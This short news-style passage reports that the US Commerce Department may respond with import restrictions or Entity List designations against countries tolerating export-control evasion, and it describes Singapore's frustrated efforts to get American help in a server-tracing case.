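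Commerce has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, The Vanguard USA reports. BIS will need those governments' help because it has so few officers in the region. Singapore has already found cooperation with Washington difficult. Its authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers, but two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington provided little help, according to RedState.
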